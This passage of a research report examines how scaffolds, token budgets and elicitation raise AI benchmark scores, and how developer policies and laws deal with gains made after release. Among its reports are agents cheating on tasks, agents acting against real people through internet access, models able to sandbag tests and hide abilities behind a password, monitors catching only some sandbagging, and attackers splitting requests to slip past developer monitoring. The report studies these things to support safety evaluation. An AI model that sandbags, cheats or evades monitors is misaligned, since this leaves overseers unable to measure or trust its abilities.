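| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.7 | 16.7 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.8 | 5.8 | 4.3 |

Haiku, Sonnet and Opus are Anthropic's small, medium and large models. As Starace predicted, their gaps on the easier questions shrink as the models become more capable. On the harder questions, Opus has the largest gap, and Starace concludes that better models may not need less elicitation.

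The last column weakens that conclusion. Nearly all of the gap for Opus is between ReAct, which had an interactive browser, and the other two scaffolds, which both had a search tool and a text editor. Opus did almost equally well in those two, while Haiku solved 51 percent of the harder questions in one and 25 percent in the other. ReAct also made 22 tool calls per attempt on the harder questions, compared with 9 and 6 for the others. Clicking through pages could explain much of that difference, and the search tool may explain much of the gap in scores.

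Some of the gap also depends on how Starace treats missing runs. Of 6,255 planned attempts, 5,907 finished, and all the missing ones belong to Anthropic's models. On the harder questions, a software fault spoiled 96 of Opus's 516 attempts in the three-role and two-phase scaffolds, and none in ReAct. The fault tended to occur after a run had grown so long that the software removed earlier material. Long runs probably involve harder questions, so leaving out the spoiled runs makes the two scaffolds look better than they were. Counting all the spoiled runs as failures halves the gap, but makes the two scaffolds look worse than they were, so the true gap is probably in between.

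Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off to control costs, although his registered plan had it on. A planning phase gives a model room to think before it acts, which reasoning mode already provides, so the scaffolds may have helped more in this study than they would in normal use. The finding evaluators can rely on most is that a weak model can lose half its score when the scaffold makes it follow a plan written in advance.

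### Scaffolds that models write for themselves

If stronger models can also build better scaffolds, the gains might grow without human effort. Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) tested this on ARC-AGI-3 in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*. A model wrote a complete scaffold, played five games with it, studied the logs and rewrote the scaffold, then repeated the cycle of playing, studying and rewriting once. They also tested each version on 20 other games that the model never got feedback on. They ran this process 27 times, across nine combinations of model and reasoning effort.

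Two rounds of revision raised the average score by 8.4 points on the five practice games but only 2.8 points on the 20 new games. The 95 percent interval for the gain on the new games runs from −1.4 to 7.4, so the average benefit there may be zero. Of the 27 final scaffolds, 15 did better than the original on the new games and 12 did worse. One revision for GPT-5.6 Sol changed how the scaffold handled memory and raised its score from 29 to 54. In another case, revisions replaced a continuous conversation with separate calls and short notes, and the score fell from 44 to 22.

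The models never kept an existing version, and even the smallest revision changed 84 lines of code. When Lehmann and Vahdati instead picked whichever version had scored best on the practice games, the average gain on new games rose to 4.5 points. They thought of this rule after seeing the results, so it needs a fresh test, but an attacker could apply it easily.

Swapping scaffolds between models showed that weak scaffold-building and weak play can each limit the score. Scores with scaffolds built by Sonnet stayed near zero even when Sol, a much stronger player, used them. Scaffolds built by Sol did not help the models Terra and Luna. Some models evidently don't benefit from a good scaffold, as the argument that gains grow as models improve assumes.

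People still built better scaffolds for some of the same models. Tycho, a scaffold developed under human direction, scored 100 on every public game with Claude Opus 5, while the scaffolds that Opus 5 built and revised for itself averaged 40 on the 20 new games. Tycho's developers used all the public games to choose their final version, so its score is somewhat inflated. Even so, a team that had tested Opus 5 only in the scaffolds the model built for itself would have missed most of what it could do.

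A stronger model left almost no room for an elaborate scaffold to improve the score. GPT-6 Astra scored between 93 and 98 with scaffolds it built itself, and its official ARC Prize score was nearly perfect with a simple scaffold that preserves the model's reasoning. Astra needs a much less sophisticated scaffold than Opus 5 did, but it still needs memory, since it did much worse when it could keep only its own notes.

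### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from studies using different baselines. A strong model may gain the most when the baseline lacks something essential, such as memory in an unfamiliar game. On programming tasks, competent scaffolds usually differ by a few points on average. How well a scaffold is connected to a benchmark can matter more than its design. Liu and Han cite a comparison of five scaffolds in which one scored 19 percent with a minimal connection to the test and 73 percent with a full one.

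The effect of scaffolding also depends on the type of task, which an average can hide. In Arjmandi's study, Opus 4.8 scored 9 points lower in Anthropic's own software than in deepagents on the 61 tasks from private code, but 24 points higher on the 19 contest problems. These differences almost exactly cancel in the average. Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the data, and 19 problems are very few, so the pattern needs confirming. Companies have trained their models and products most heavily for programming, so an evaluator should be slow to assume that a small gap there carries over to planning laboratory work or attacking a network.

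Differences between model families can look like differences in capability. On GAIA's harder questions, Opus 4.7's gap was far larger than GPT-5.5's, although both were their companies' leading models. Training may also tie a model to one scaffold. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on records from one scaffold lost up to 29 points in another, while models without that training varied far less. As more companies train their models inside their own products, a neutral scaffold could become a worse guide to what those models can do.

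The evidence best supports the conclusion that strong models no longer gain much from being told to plan, or from special tools for jobs they can do with a command line. No study here shows a similar decline in the value of memory, or of a scaffold built for one difficult job.

### An experiment that would decide it

A decisive test would compare the gain from a good scaffold across several generations of models, with everything else equal. Researchers could run four successive models from each of two companies in a sound, plain loop with a full history, a command line and a method for shortening old text. A separate team would then have the same amount of time, perhaps four weeks, to build the best scaffold it could for each model. The team would use practice tasks, and the researchers would measure the gain over the plain loop on private ones.

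Both scaffolds would need the same tools and token budget, and every model would need to run in its normal reasoning mode. Running each tuned scaffold with all the other models would show whether an improvement came from the builders' growing skill or from the newer model's ability to use the scaffold. The tasks should cover programming, research and simulated cyberattacks, and vary enough in difficulty that every model solves between about 20 and 80 percent of some large group of them, which avoids saturation.

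The test would need many tasks. Liu and Han calculate that with 445 tasks, a test would detect a 5-point difference between two scaffolds 80% of the time. Comparing the gains of two models combines the noise from both, so a test with 445 tasks would detect a change of about 7 points at the same rate, and detecting a 5-point change would take roughly 900 tasks. Repeated runs would add to the cost. Lehmann and Vahdati estimate that evaluating each of their 81 scaffolds ten times would cost about $145,000.

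If, on every type of task, the tuned scaffold multiplied the odds of success by four for the oldest models but only 1.2 for the newest, evaluators could safely narrow their margins. If the factor fell for programming but stayed near four for cyberattacks, they would need a separate margin for each ability.

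## Can evaluators find the gains before release?

Many of the largest gains from scaffolding came from simple changes that an evaluator could have made before release. Evaluators can probably find most gains of this familiar kind if they read the agent's transcripts and pay for long runs.

### A careful search

In July 2025, AISI published its protocol for elicitation experiments. Under the protocol, researchers first measure a baseline so they can tell what each later change adds. They choose a method of analysis and run a small pilot. They then fix egregious failures, give the model suitable tools and work through the prompting techniques that might help. They also report the changes that didn't help, so colleagues don't try them again.

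Attackers differ in their skill at building agents, their subject knowledge and their computing resources, and AISI uses elicitation experiments to represent these differences. A good programmer may build an excellent scaffold for laboratory planning but miss a poor answer that a chemist would notice, so a test that represents a well-equipped group needs both.

An evaluator should try several scaffolds with each new model, because Claude Code raised Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench but lowered Opus 4.1's. General guidance offers little help with designing them. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, leaves scaffold design to more specialised guides, including one from METR.

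AISI's protocol also covers *data leakage*, which here means information about the test tasks reaching the people or models improving the agent. The usual precaution is to improve the agent on one set of tasks and measure it on another. Tuning on the test tasks can make an evaluator overestimate a dangerous ability, which may seem cautious, but it can also lead them to pick a scaffold that suits those tasks and does worse elsewhere. In Lehmann and Vahdati's experiment, most of the gain on the practice games didn't carry over to new ones.

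When further changes stop helping, the evaluator may have found everything or may have run out of ideas. Two teams working separately could give better evidence. Suppose one team finds 12 useful changes, the other finds 10, and 8 are the same. The second team found two thirds of the first team's changes, so if the two searches were independent, its 10 changes are probably about two thirds of all there are to find. That makes about 15 in total, of which the teams have found 14. (Ecologists estimate animal populations this way, by marking the animals they catch and counting the marked ones in a second catch.) However, teams with similar backgrounds tend to have the same ideas, so more than one change is probably still missing.

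### Reading the transcripts

A score doesn't show why a model failed. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* examines 6,390 transcripts from nine anonymised models, which each attempted 71 hacking exercises ten times. A transcript records what an agent wrote, which tools it used and what the tools returned. The researchers read some of the failed attempts, noted anything suspicious, and used programs and another language model to find out how common each problem was.

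The model B4 refused to do the task in about 30 percent of its attempts, so its score didn't show whether it could do the tasks it refused. It repeatedly submitted its refusals as answers, calling the submission tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. A warning about the developer's usage policy appeared in 31 percent of another model's transcripts.

Other faults were harder to spot. Three models worked for a while and then declared the task impossible or asked the user for help, although there was no user. Two reasoning models hardly used their reasoning mode, even though the researchers had set it to high. AISI didn't test which of these faults would disappear with a different prompt or agent, so the study shows where scores may be too low but not how much fixing the faults would raise them.

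Evaluators can't read thousands of long transcripts in full. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) suggests starting with runs that reached the token limit or hit tool errors, and with models that failed easy tasks but solved harder ones. An error such as "command not found" points to a missing tool, which the evaluator can install. The paper also recommends checking unusually short successes, because the model may have found an unintended shortcut.

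Simple searches of a model's transcripts miss a lot. When a model did unexpectedly badly on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking exercises, Dubois and colleagues searched its messages for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few refusals but missed others that used different words. People had to read some of the transcripts to find those.

### Fifty million tokens

Some failed runs show no mistake in the transcript because the agent was still making progress when its budget ran out. Until recently, a larger budget rarely changed the result, since models lost track of their work or couldn't recover from mistakes. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that this began to change with models from November 2025.

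AISI and Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, each ran older and newer models on some of their private hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both compressed earlier material so that the agents could continue after the context window filled up. Larger budgets helped every model, but helped the newer ones most. About 8 percent of AISI's tasks went unsolved until the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. The newer models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget.

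In AISI's tests, the success rate rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 percent with 50 million. The budget grows 25-fold, which is log₂ 25, or about 4.6 doublings, so the gain per doubling is

(30 − 5) / 4.64 ≈ 5.4 points

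If the trend held, two more doublings, to 200 million tokens, would raise the success rate to about 41 percent. If the capability threshold were 35 percent, the model would score below it at 50 million tokens and cross it at about 100 million.

The trend can't hold everywhere, because the same line gives a negative success rate below about 1 million tokens and more than 100 percent above about 400 billion. It could flatten long before 400 billion, because extra tokens don't help an agent that has already made a fatal mistake, lacks knowledge it needs, or lost a detail when the scaffold shortened its history. It could also become steeper for a while if many attempts are stopping just short of the goal. AISI's figures of 5 and 30 percent are an illustration, and it says its samples were too small to estimate success rates precisely.

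### Where the curves flatten

An evaluator can measure success at many budgets with one set of runs by giving each attempt the largest budget, recording when the agent succeeds, and counting the attempt as a failure at any budget that would have run out before then. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) uses this method for hacking and for defensive investigations. More money and more tokens raised success on Cybench, but on the defensive benchmark, spending more than $0.80 per question did not meaningfully improve results.

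*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) compared budgets across several fields, using one simple scaffold that summarised old text and let the model keep submitting new answers. The table gives the average gain for six models when the budget rose from the top of its usual range to the largest tested.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Gain in points |
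|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line jobs) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software changes) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The rows cover very different increases, from less than double to more than 600-fold, so the gains aren't directly comparable. To check whether a score is still rising at the largest budget, McFadyen and colleagues calculate

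growth at the limit = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2

The growth rate is the number of points that a tenfold increase in tokens would add at the current pace. A score that rises from 60 to 61 in the last doubling of tokens has a growth rate of 3.3, and a rate below 1 counts as weak. On AISI's hacking exercises, all ten models were still above that level at 50 million tokens. On TLO, a long simulated cyberattack, three of five models were still above it at 100 million. The other two had levelled off, probably because Claude Sonnet 4.5 was too weak to get much further and Mythos Preview was already completing most of the steps.

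A flat curve shows that more tokens no longer help in that scaffold, but a different scaffold might still raise the score. On SWE-Bench Pro, when McFadyen and colleagues told the models whether each answer was right, 31 percent of attempts ended because the model kept repeating much the same wrong answer, and only 0.3 percent ended because the tokens ran out. A larger token budget wouldn't help an agent stuck in this way, but a prompt to try another approach might, as might a second model that tries different solutions.

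Scores also depend on the rules of the test. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models submit more answers added 25 points when they got feedback on whether each answer was right, and 9 points when they didn't. A hacker usually finds out whether a login has worked, so a hacking test without such feedback may understate the danger. An attacker planning an experiment may have no quick way to check an answer, in which case the same feedback would make the model look too capable.

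An evaluator also has to decide how to divide a budget among attempts. On Humanity's Last Exam, splitting the same budget among ten attempts raised the average success rate from 42 to 61 percent. On FrontierMath, the rate rose only from 63 to 65 percent, and three of the newest models did worse.

In AISI's example, an evaluator could use 200 million tokens for one long attempt, with a 41 percent chance of success, or for four attempts of 50 million each. If each of the four independently has a 30 percent chance, at least one succeeds 76 percent of the time. But if the model always solves the same three tasks in ten and never solves the others, the extra attempts leave the success rate at 30 percent. An evaluator can tell these cases apart only by running each task several times and reporting the results for each one.

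Some tests use a small token budget on purpose. In May 2026, AISI explained that it limits agents to 2.5 million tokens when it calculates time horizons, because agents with larger budgets succeed too often for the calculation to work. AISI acknowledges that the limit and its simple scaffold understate what models can do, so the figures are more useful for comparing models than for deciding whether to release them.

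### Cost per success

Long attempts are relatively cheap. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and at most $60. Irregular's 1,000-turn runs cost less than $1 on average for easier tasks and up to $20 for medium and most hard ones, though a few of the hardest approached $100. At AISI's average price, five attempts at each of 71 exercises would cost about $3,600. Doing this for ten scaffolds would cost about $36,000, which a large developer can easily afford.

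Irregular proposed *cost per success* as a measure of whether an attack makes economic sense. It is the cost of all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of successes. With a tiny budget almost nothing succeeds, so cost per success is very high. As the budget grows, it falls because more attempts succeed, then rises again when the extra money mostly prolongs runs that will fail anyway. AISI found this pattern on difficult tasks and suggests that evaluators look for the budget at which cost per success is lowest.

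That budget may be far too small to show what a model can do. The table extends AISI's example, assuming that the logarithmic trend holds and that cost rises in proportion to the token limit, starting at $10 for 50 million tokens.

| Token limit | Success rate | Cost per attempt | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 5% | $0.40 | $8 |
| 3 million | 8% | $0.60 | $7 |
| 10 million | 17% | $2 | $11 |
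| 50 million | 30% | $10 | $33 |
| 200 million | 41% | $40 | $98 |

The cost per success is lowest at about 3 million tokens, where the model succeeds only 8 percent of the time. An evaluator who stopped there would miss most of the model's ability. For a thief who expects to steal $100,000, the difference between $7 and $98 hardly matters. Repeated short attempts also fail on tasks that only long attempts solve, such as the 8 percent of tasks that AISI's agents solved only with more than 10 million tokens. Cost per success is better for estimating how many people could afford an attack than for setting a safety test's budget.

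### Thirty-six dollars of computing

Attackers can also use computing power to improve the agent itself. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) measured how much a small computing budget could improve an agent built on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model. They used 54 of the high-school exercises in InterCode-CTF to improve the agent and another 36 to test it. The original agent solved 58 percent of the test exercises on a single attempt.

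Wei and colleagues had a budget of eight hours on one H100, an Nvidia AI chip, and that computing time cost less than $36. They tried five kinds of change: more attempts, longer attempts, revised prompts, further training and a revised scaffold. Letting the model revise its instructions after a failure worked best. It raised the success rate by more than 40 percent relative to the baseline, a gain of at least 23 percentage points, to 81 percent or more.

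Part of this gain comes from retries, because the baseline allows one attempt and the best result allows several. An attacker can retry when practising on a copy of the target, but not when a failed attempt locks the account or alerts the defenders. The exercises were also easy and the model is weak by current standards, so the 40 percent figure may not apply to a leading model on a hard task.

In another respect, the experiment understates what attackers could do, because the agent had no help from experts, stronger models or outside information. Wei and colleagues compare seven earlier evaluations, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's, none of which let an agent revise its prompts or scaffold. They recommend that evaluators at least increase the number of attempts and turns until the score stops rising, and show evidence that it has stopped.

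### Tests, promises and a forecast

Evaluators can supplement their own tests with information from the developer and a forecast. METR used both in its November 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The report considers two dangers: AI that speeds up AI research more than tenfold, and agents that acquire resources and keep themselves running without human control.

METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes on software tasks, with a 95 percent interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. It allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, its largest budget up to then, but the benefit beyond 5 million was modest. The steady gains in AISI's hacking tests therefore don't carry over to every kind of task. METR then looked for reasons why its estimate might be too low:

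| Change to the analysis | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| None | 2 h 42 min |
| Leave out seven faulty tasks | 3 h 28 min |
| Count successful cheating as success | 3 h 50 min |
| Both | About 5 h 15 min |

METR also tried OpenAI's Codex scaffold and a simple scaffold that summarised old text. Both seemed to do worse than METR's own scaffold, although the comparison used somewhat different tasks.

OpenAI answered questions about matters METR couldn't test. It said that it had not suppressed the relevant abilities, that it knew of no evidence contradicting METR's main results, and that it had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. METR did not verify these statements. They are useful because a developer usually knows more than an outsider about how to get the best from its model, but they can't cover techniques OpenAI had not yet discovered.

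The forecast estimated how capable OpenAI's models might become in the following six months:

1. METR resampled its data many times to get a range of plausible values for the current time horizon and its rate of growth.
2. It started each projection 60 days early, in case OpenAI had had a similar model internally for some time.
3. For each future date, it took the value that only 2.5 percent of the projections exceeded.

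The forecast gave 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR judged that most reasonable versions of the forecast would stay below 20 hours. It considered that too low for either danger and concluded that the risk was low.

The forecast is about new models, but it also leaves some margin for better scaffolds. A scaffold would have to multiply GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon by more than seven to raise it from 2 hours 42 minutes to 20 hours. If the true horizon is at the top of METR's interval, a factor of 3.4 would be enough.

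METR had little time for this work. It received the model on November 4 and the final version on November 7. On November 12, it learned that a bug might have affected that version and that it should ideally repeat its tests. It sent OpenAI a draft on November 14, ten days after first receiving the model, whereas its scaffold work on GPT-4 had taken about a year.

METR warns that a breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computing power could break the trend. Results on a single hard task can also change abruptly from one model to the next, and evaluators can't extrapolate a trend when all the earlier scores are zero. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network that AISI built without deliberately including a way in. With safeguards switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt to take over the network, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded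 in every completed run.

### Gains that a test can't reach

The most obvious gap is that evaluators can't test a model with scaffolds and tools that don't exist yet. One way to put an upper bound on a risk is to test the model with people who are at least as skilled as those who might misuse it. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* doubts that a developer could find a team to stand in for "the entirety of the ML research community", which may go on improving scaffolds for years. It suggests forecasting these improvements and monitoring them after release.

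Specialist data is a problem even with today's methods, because an evaluator can't reproduce a private collection of software flaws or a laboratory's unpublished notes. The evaluator can still test how much such information would matter. If an agent fails a simulated attack but completes it when given one missing fact, anyone who already has that fact could succeed with the agent. If it still fails, the missing data was probably not the only obstacle.

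Models can also work together. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the policy institute RAND, reports that one model built on another model's progress, which saved time and money. Evaluators can test some combinations, but ten models make 45 pairs, and a model's most useful partner may not be released until after the evaluation.

Evaluators also have to avoid causing harm. AISI used to give agents internet access in some cyber tests because attackers have it. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that in a small number of runs, agents used this access to act against real people. AISI paused its riskiest tests and tightened the controls before resuming them. Attackers don't face these controls, so a safer test may miss abilities that depend on open internet access.

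Finally, a model might fail on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. More attempts and better scaffolds don't help much if it does this every time. METR thought GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could easily recognise METR's tasks as tests. METR examined 81 transcripts that included the model's reasoning and found no sign of sandbagging. But the automated monitor used for many of them had caught only 79 percent of artificial examples in an earlier check. A model might also sandbag without writing about it.

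In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), researchers trained models to reveal certain abilities only when given a password, then tested ways of drawing them out without it. Fine-tuning worked best, so an evaluator who can only send prompts is at a disadvantage. But the researchers had installed the hiding themselves and knew what to look for, so even success with fine-tuning is only indirect evidence about a model that hides an ability strategically.

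## Who must account for capabilities added after release?

A developer decides whether to release a model but doesn't control what other people build around it. Poetiq, not Google, wrote the scaffold that sharply raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2. If a scaffold like that made a model dangerous, people could reasonably disagree about which company should be responsible for the harm.

The case for holding the developer responsible is that every later use depends on its decision to release the model. The developer also knows the model best, and it can expect better scaffolds to follow even if it can't predict any particular one. Regulators can also watch a handful of developers far more easily than thousands of scaffold builders.

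The builder, however, chooses the tools, the permissions and often the target, and may keep the whole design secret. A developer held responsible for everything anyone might build could release very little. But criminals won't report their scaffolds, so making builders solely responsible would leave nobody accountable in advance for the worst ones. Law-abiding builders could still have a smaller duty, such as telling the developer when a scaffold greatly increases a dangerous ability, because attackers can copy published designs.

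Current rules put nearly all the duty on developers. They are fairly strict about testing before release, but much vaguer about what should happen when someone builds a better scaffold afterward.

### Models behind an interface and open weights

The strongest models run on their developers' own computers, and customers reach them through an interface. Every prompt and reply passes through the developer's servers, no matter how a customer's scaffold divides up a task. The developer can look for signs of an attack, close accounts or withdraw the model. It can also test the same model with a newly published scaffold.

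This view is incomplete, because the tools run on the customer's machine and the developer sees only the output that the scaffold sends back to the model. An attacker can split a job into harmless-looking requests, spread them over several accounts, or send some to another company's model. Monitoring also takes a lot of compute. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring has a compute overhead of about 20 percent.

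When a model's weights are open, anyone can download and run it, and the developer can't see what they do with it or take it back. Users can also fine-tune it, and Wei and colleagues spent less than $36 on computing to substantially improve an agent built on an open model. A retest after release can still help the developer warn defenders or give it a reason to keep its next model closed.

An open model therefore needs a margin that lasts much longer. Suppose better scaffolds multiply a model's odds of completing a simulated attack by 1.5 every six months, and the capability threshold is a 50 percent success rate. If later gains multiply the odds by g in total, the highest safe score at release is 1 / (1 + g).

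| Time the margin has to cover | Total factor g | Highest safe score at release |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 1.5 | 40% |
| One year | 2.25 | 31% |
| Three years | 11.4 | 8% |

A developer that retests every six months and will actually restrict the model if necessary could release at 40 percent, but one that publishes weights people will use for three years would have to stop at 8 percent. The factor of 1.5 is an assumption, and real gains would probably slow as builders moved on to newer models. Stolen weights create the same problem as published ones, so a developer that relies on monitoring also needs good security.

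### Anthropic's numerical rules and what replaced them

Anthropic's voluntary safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), once had numerical rules for margins and retesting, and its change log shows how Anthropic removed them.

| | September 2023 | October 2024 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When to assess again | Every three months | After a fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of post-training enhancements | A report on all public models every three to six months |
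| Margin | A sixfold buffer | Informal estimates of future gains | No fixed margin |
| Effort spent on elicitation | 1 percent of compute | Enough to match likely attackers | No fixed amount |

*Effective compute* is training compute adjusted for improvements in training methods. The 2024 rule also counted months of enhancements made after training, presumably including scaffolds, so Anthropic could need to do a new assessment as time passed, even if it had trained nothing new.

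Anthropic had reasons for each change. It found that testing every three months made its teams favour frequent tests over thorough ones. It dropped the sixfold buffer because the science of evaluation was too immature to support a precise figure. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) admits that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer, and that some evaluations lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting or choosing the best of several answers. It thought it unlikely that these gaps had hidden much ability.

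The old sixfold buffer would have been too small in any case. On the example benchmark used earlier, it is worth about 9 points, and several enhancements in Davidson and colleagues' survey were each worth more. But an outsider could at least check whether Anthropic had kept to it.

Under its current policy, Anthropic publishes a *Risk Report* every three to six months that covers all its publicly deployed models. It also promises a separate analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. A new scaffold for an existing model doesn't trigger such an analysis, so any findings about the capabilities it adds could wait until the next regular report.

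Anthropic has also changed what it commits to do after a bad result. It originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Since February 2026, it has committed to delay mainly in cases that depend on its competitors, such as when it has a clear lead. It argues that if one careful company paused, less careful ones could set the pace of AI development. A retest now leads to a published risk assessment, with no guarantee that Anthropic will restrict the model.

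### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI takes on responsibility for other people's scaffolds more explicitly. It says its tests should approximate everything an attacker could get out of the model. It promises to use the highest settings, a version of the model that rarely refuses, and "the best presently-available scaffolds". It also treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

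Some of OpenAI's thresholds already include tools. At the Critical level for cybersecurity, a "tool-augmented model" can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. *Path to Astra* explains that OpenAI judged in September 2026 that Astra had reached this level "with the right tools and access". A better tool can therefore move a model past this kind of threshold without any change to its weights.

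OpenAI's framework lists events that call for a new assessment, including major agents of its own and significant changes in how it offers an existing model, such as allowing fine-tuning or publishing the weights. The list doesn't include scaffolds built by outsiders. For those, OpenAI promises to follow developments in elicitation and "reassess our evaluations as needed", which lets the company decide when to do so. Constantin reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework.

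In May 2026, OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with European and Californian rules. In it, OpenAI commits to "appropriate safety margins" and gives the example that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule that out, even without direct evidence. This is a sensible way to handle an uncertain test, but OpenAI doesn't express the margin as a number, so nobody outside the company can calculate how much improvement in scaffolding it would cover.

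OpenAI also promises to record "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". That could be the most useful commitment for dealing with scaffolds. If staff recorded, for example, that a model's safety argument fails once any agent completes a certain public exercise, they would know in advance when to reopen the decision.

METR's survey of safety policies lists Google DeepMind among the companies whose policies cover both elicitation and the frequency of evaluations. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the company reported using scaffolds in tests of hacking, machine-learning research and deception, and making 10 to 50 attempts at each hacking task, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). In the research tests, it compared 43 runs of 45 minutes with 16 runs of two hours. Each set totals about 32 hours,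 so the comparison could show whether the model did better with many short attempts or fewer long ones.

### What the law adds

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a developer can show compliance by signing a code of practice. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of the code's safety chapter, signatories must use "at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods" that match both the abilities of likely attackers and the way people will probably use the model. Examples include scaffolding, tools, fine-tuning and extra computation during a test.

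"State of the art" is the clearest legal standard for elicitation, and it has the advantage of rising as techniques improve. A plain retrieval scaffold might have met it in 2023 but wouldn't now. However, the standard covers only what people already know how to do, and the largest surprises came from scaffolds that someone built afterwards.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. Anthropic lists other duties, including publishing a report before releasing a powerful new model and giving notice of critical safety incidents within 15 days. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, developers can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework, but it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

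The law therefore gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague. A developer that promises to retest within 30 days of a major new scaffold breaks its promise if it misses the deadline, but a promise to retest "as needed" is very hard to break. Anthropic and OpenAI each have separate documents for legal compliance and voluntary policy. Anthropic describes its voluntary policy as its view of best practice, even where that goes beyond the law. A commitment that appears only in the voluntary document is probably harder to enforce.

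Enforcement is also a weak point. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law provides "no systematic way to verify compliance", so California's attorney general has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and suspicion. These are unlikely to reveal poor elicitation, because a developer that stopped looking too early may not know it missed anything. SB 53 also spares smaller companies, so a start-up that builds a powerful scaffold on someone else's model probably has no duties under it.

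Federal rules are mostly voluntary. Under an executive order of June 2, 2026, the government set up a framework for reviewing leading models. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote to President Trump in September asking him to publish the framework. While the process is confidential, outsiders can't tell which scaffolds or budgets the reviewers use.

### Do companies test their strongest versions?

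The Future of Life Institute looked for reported elicitation methods in the tests of eight developers' models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described some methods, while Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba mentioned none. Anthropic's details included flexible token limits and a scaffold that summarises old text. OpenAI reported using specially trained versions, scaffolds and prompts, but its report on GPT-5 didn't specify which test used which technique, so a reader can't tell whether a model scored low on a particular test despite a serious attempt to raise its score.

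*AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, by a former OpenAI employee, goes further. It argues that developers should train special versions to find out how capable a model can become at one dangerous task, such as designing a new bioweapon. Only OpenAI had committed to this, and there was limited public evidence that it had followed through. One commenter objected that the most capable version of a model doesn't exist yet at release, since people keep building scaffolds. The former employee agreed, but replied that companies sometimes have specialised versions in-house and don't seem to test even those.

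Companies have practical reasons for doing less. OpenAI says it now releases models more often, so it relies on automated tests it can repeat quickly and does deeper studies from time to time. In 2024, Anthropic extended its testing interval to six months, partly to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation". A model version trained to design weapons is also dangerous in itself, so the company would have to guard it.

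OpenAI decides whether to fine-tune a model for its tests based on the access users will have, and does so if it plans to release the weights. A developer can reasonably skip fine-tuning for a model that users can't fine-tune, provided nobody steals it. That reasoning doesn't justify testing with weak scaffolds, because any customer with access to the interface can build a scaffold.

The December 2025 review of company frameworks found them too loose to determine whether elicitation matches the effort of likely attackers. Even the rule it approved of, which ties testing effort to attackers' resources, doesn't specify those resources, so nobody can check whether the two match. If the rule named, for example, a team of five programmers with $100,000 and three months, an evaluator would know roughly how hard to try.

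The review scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that matched the best competitor on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so most could improve a great deal by adopting practices already in use. The reviewers singled out phrases such as "as appropriate", which make it hard to predict what a company will do or to determine whether it has met its commitments.

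These scores measure companies' written commitments, not the quality of their testing, so a company with a poor document may still test well. The scores also predate Anthropic's February 2026 policy rewrite. Still, regulators and customers who want to know whether a company will retest a model have little besides its written commitment to rely on.

### When to test again

A retesting rule needs a trigger that someone can observe and that doesn't go off every day. The cases from earlier sections show what each of four possible triggers would have caught.

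| Trigger | A gain it would have caught | Where it would have failed |
|---|---|---|
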